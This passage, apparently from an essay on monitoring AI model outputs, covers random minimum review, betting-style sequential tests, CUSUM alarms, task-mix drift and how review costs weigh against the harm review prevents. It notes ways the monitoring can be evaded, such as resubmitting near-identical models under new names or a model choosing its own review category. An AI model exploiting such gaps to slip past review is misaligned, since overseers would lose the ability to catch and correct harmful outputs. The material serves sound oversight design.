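The random minimum review continues after a stop, but some events should bring back more intensive review. A new model version is the clearest case, since a clean record for one version doesn't guarantee that the next will perform as well. The team can start a new betting test at 1 and use the old record only to choose the stakes, because the error limit holds for any stakes. Changes to a model's instructions or tools may also justify a new test, since they can alter its behaviour.

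A developer shouldn't be able to escape a bad record easily. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out that a developer could respond to a penalty on one model by releasing a nearly identical one under a new name. Repeated testing has the same weakness. If each test has a 5% risk of passing a bad model, a developer who submits 14 trivial variations of one has up to a 51% chance of getting at least one through. The team can prevent this by allowing a 2.5% risk on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

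A change in the mix of tasks can make a claim about the failure rate false even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 5% of database changes and 0.1% of everything else. If database changes make up 2% of its work, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If they grow to 20%, the rate rises to about 1.1%, and the claim that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad no longer holds. The team can track the mix of tasks without human judgments and reopen review when the mix changes.

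A fault found by random review is harder to interpret. If reviewers check 1% of outputs and have an 80% chance of recognising a fault, one detected fault suggests about 125 bad outputs, but the 95% interval runs from 3 to about 700. The team should immediately search stored outputs for similar faults and, if the fault is serious, reopen review.

A team that tolerates a low rate of minor faults would never stop reviewing if it reopened review for each one. It can instead bet that the failure rate has risen, for example from a tolerable 0.5% to 2%. If reviewers recognise 80% of faults and make no false objections, each fault they find multiplies the betting balance by 4 and each clean judgment multiplies it by 0.988. Whenever the balance falls below 1, the team resets it to 1, so that a long clean record can't hide a sudden rise in failures.

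This method is called CUSUM. If the team reopens review when the money reaches 9,000, false alarms are at least 9,000 judgments apart on average, or about a month at 300 judgments a day. If the rate of bad outputs rises to 2%, the alarm is triggered after about three days. By then, a model with 30,000 outputs a day has produced about 1,800 bad ones. That may be acceptable if the bad outputs are untidy code, but not if they lose customer data.

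### Does the minimum waste judgments?

Most of the outputs in a random sample are good, and many looked safe from the start. In the earlier example with three outputs, judging the safest one was worth nothing because no verdict would have changed the decision. Varas and colleagues similarly note that random inspections may come when there is little to learn. Random review also takes time. At 30,000 outputs a day and ten minutes per judgment, a 1% minimum requires 50 hours of reviewing every day.

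But that example did not count what the team learns about the model as part of a judgment's value. An output looks safe because an AI judge gave it a good score or because similar outputs were good in the past. Without some random review, the team cannot check whether either sign is still reliable. As with SOLD, a very low minimum would also slow down any test that uses the weighted judgments.

The right minimum depends on the harm it can prevent. Suppose a judgment costs $20, the model develops a harmful habit about once a year, each bad output then costs $500, and the team fixes the habit at the first catch. With a 1% minimum, review costs about $2.2 million a year and the habit does about $60,000 of damage. A 0.17% minimum gives the lowest total cost, with about $370,000 each for review and damage. In this case, the objection is correct about a 1% minimum but not about having a minimum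 at all, since without one the habit could continue indefinitely. If each bad output cost about $17,500, a 1% minimum would have the lowest total cost.

A team can set a higher minimum for outputs that could do more harm, as long as the model can't choose the category. For a team with few outputs, a 1% minimum may be too low to be useful. At 100 outputs a day, it produces one judgment a day, so 299 judgments take ten months. Such a team could store its outputs and draw one larger sample from the whole month. The estimate for that month is as valid as with daily draws, but faults remain in use longer before anyone finds them.
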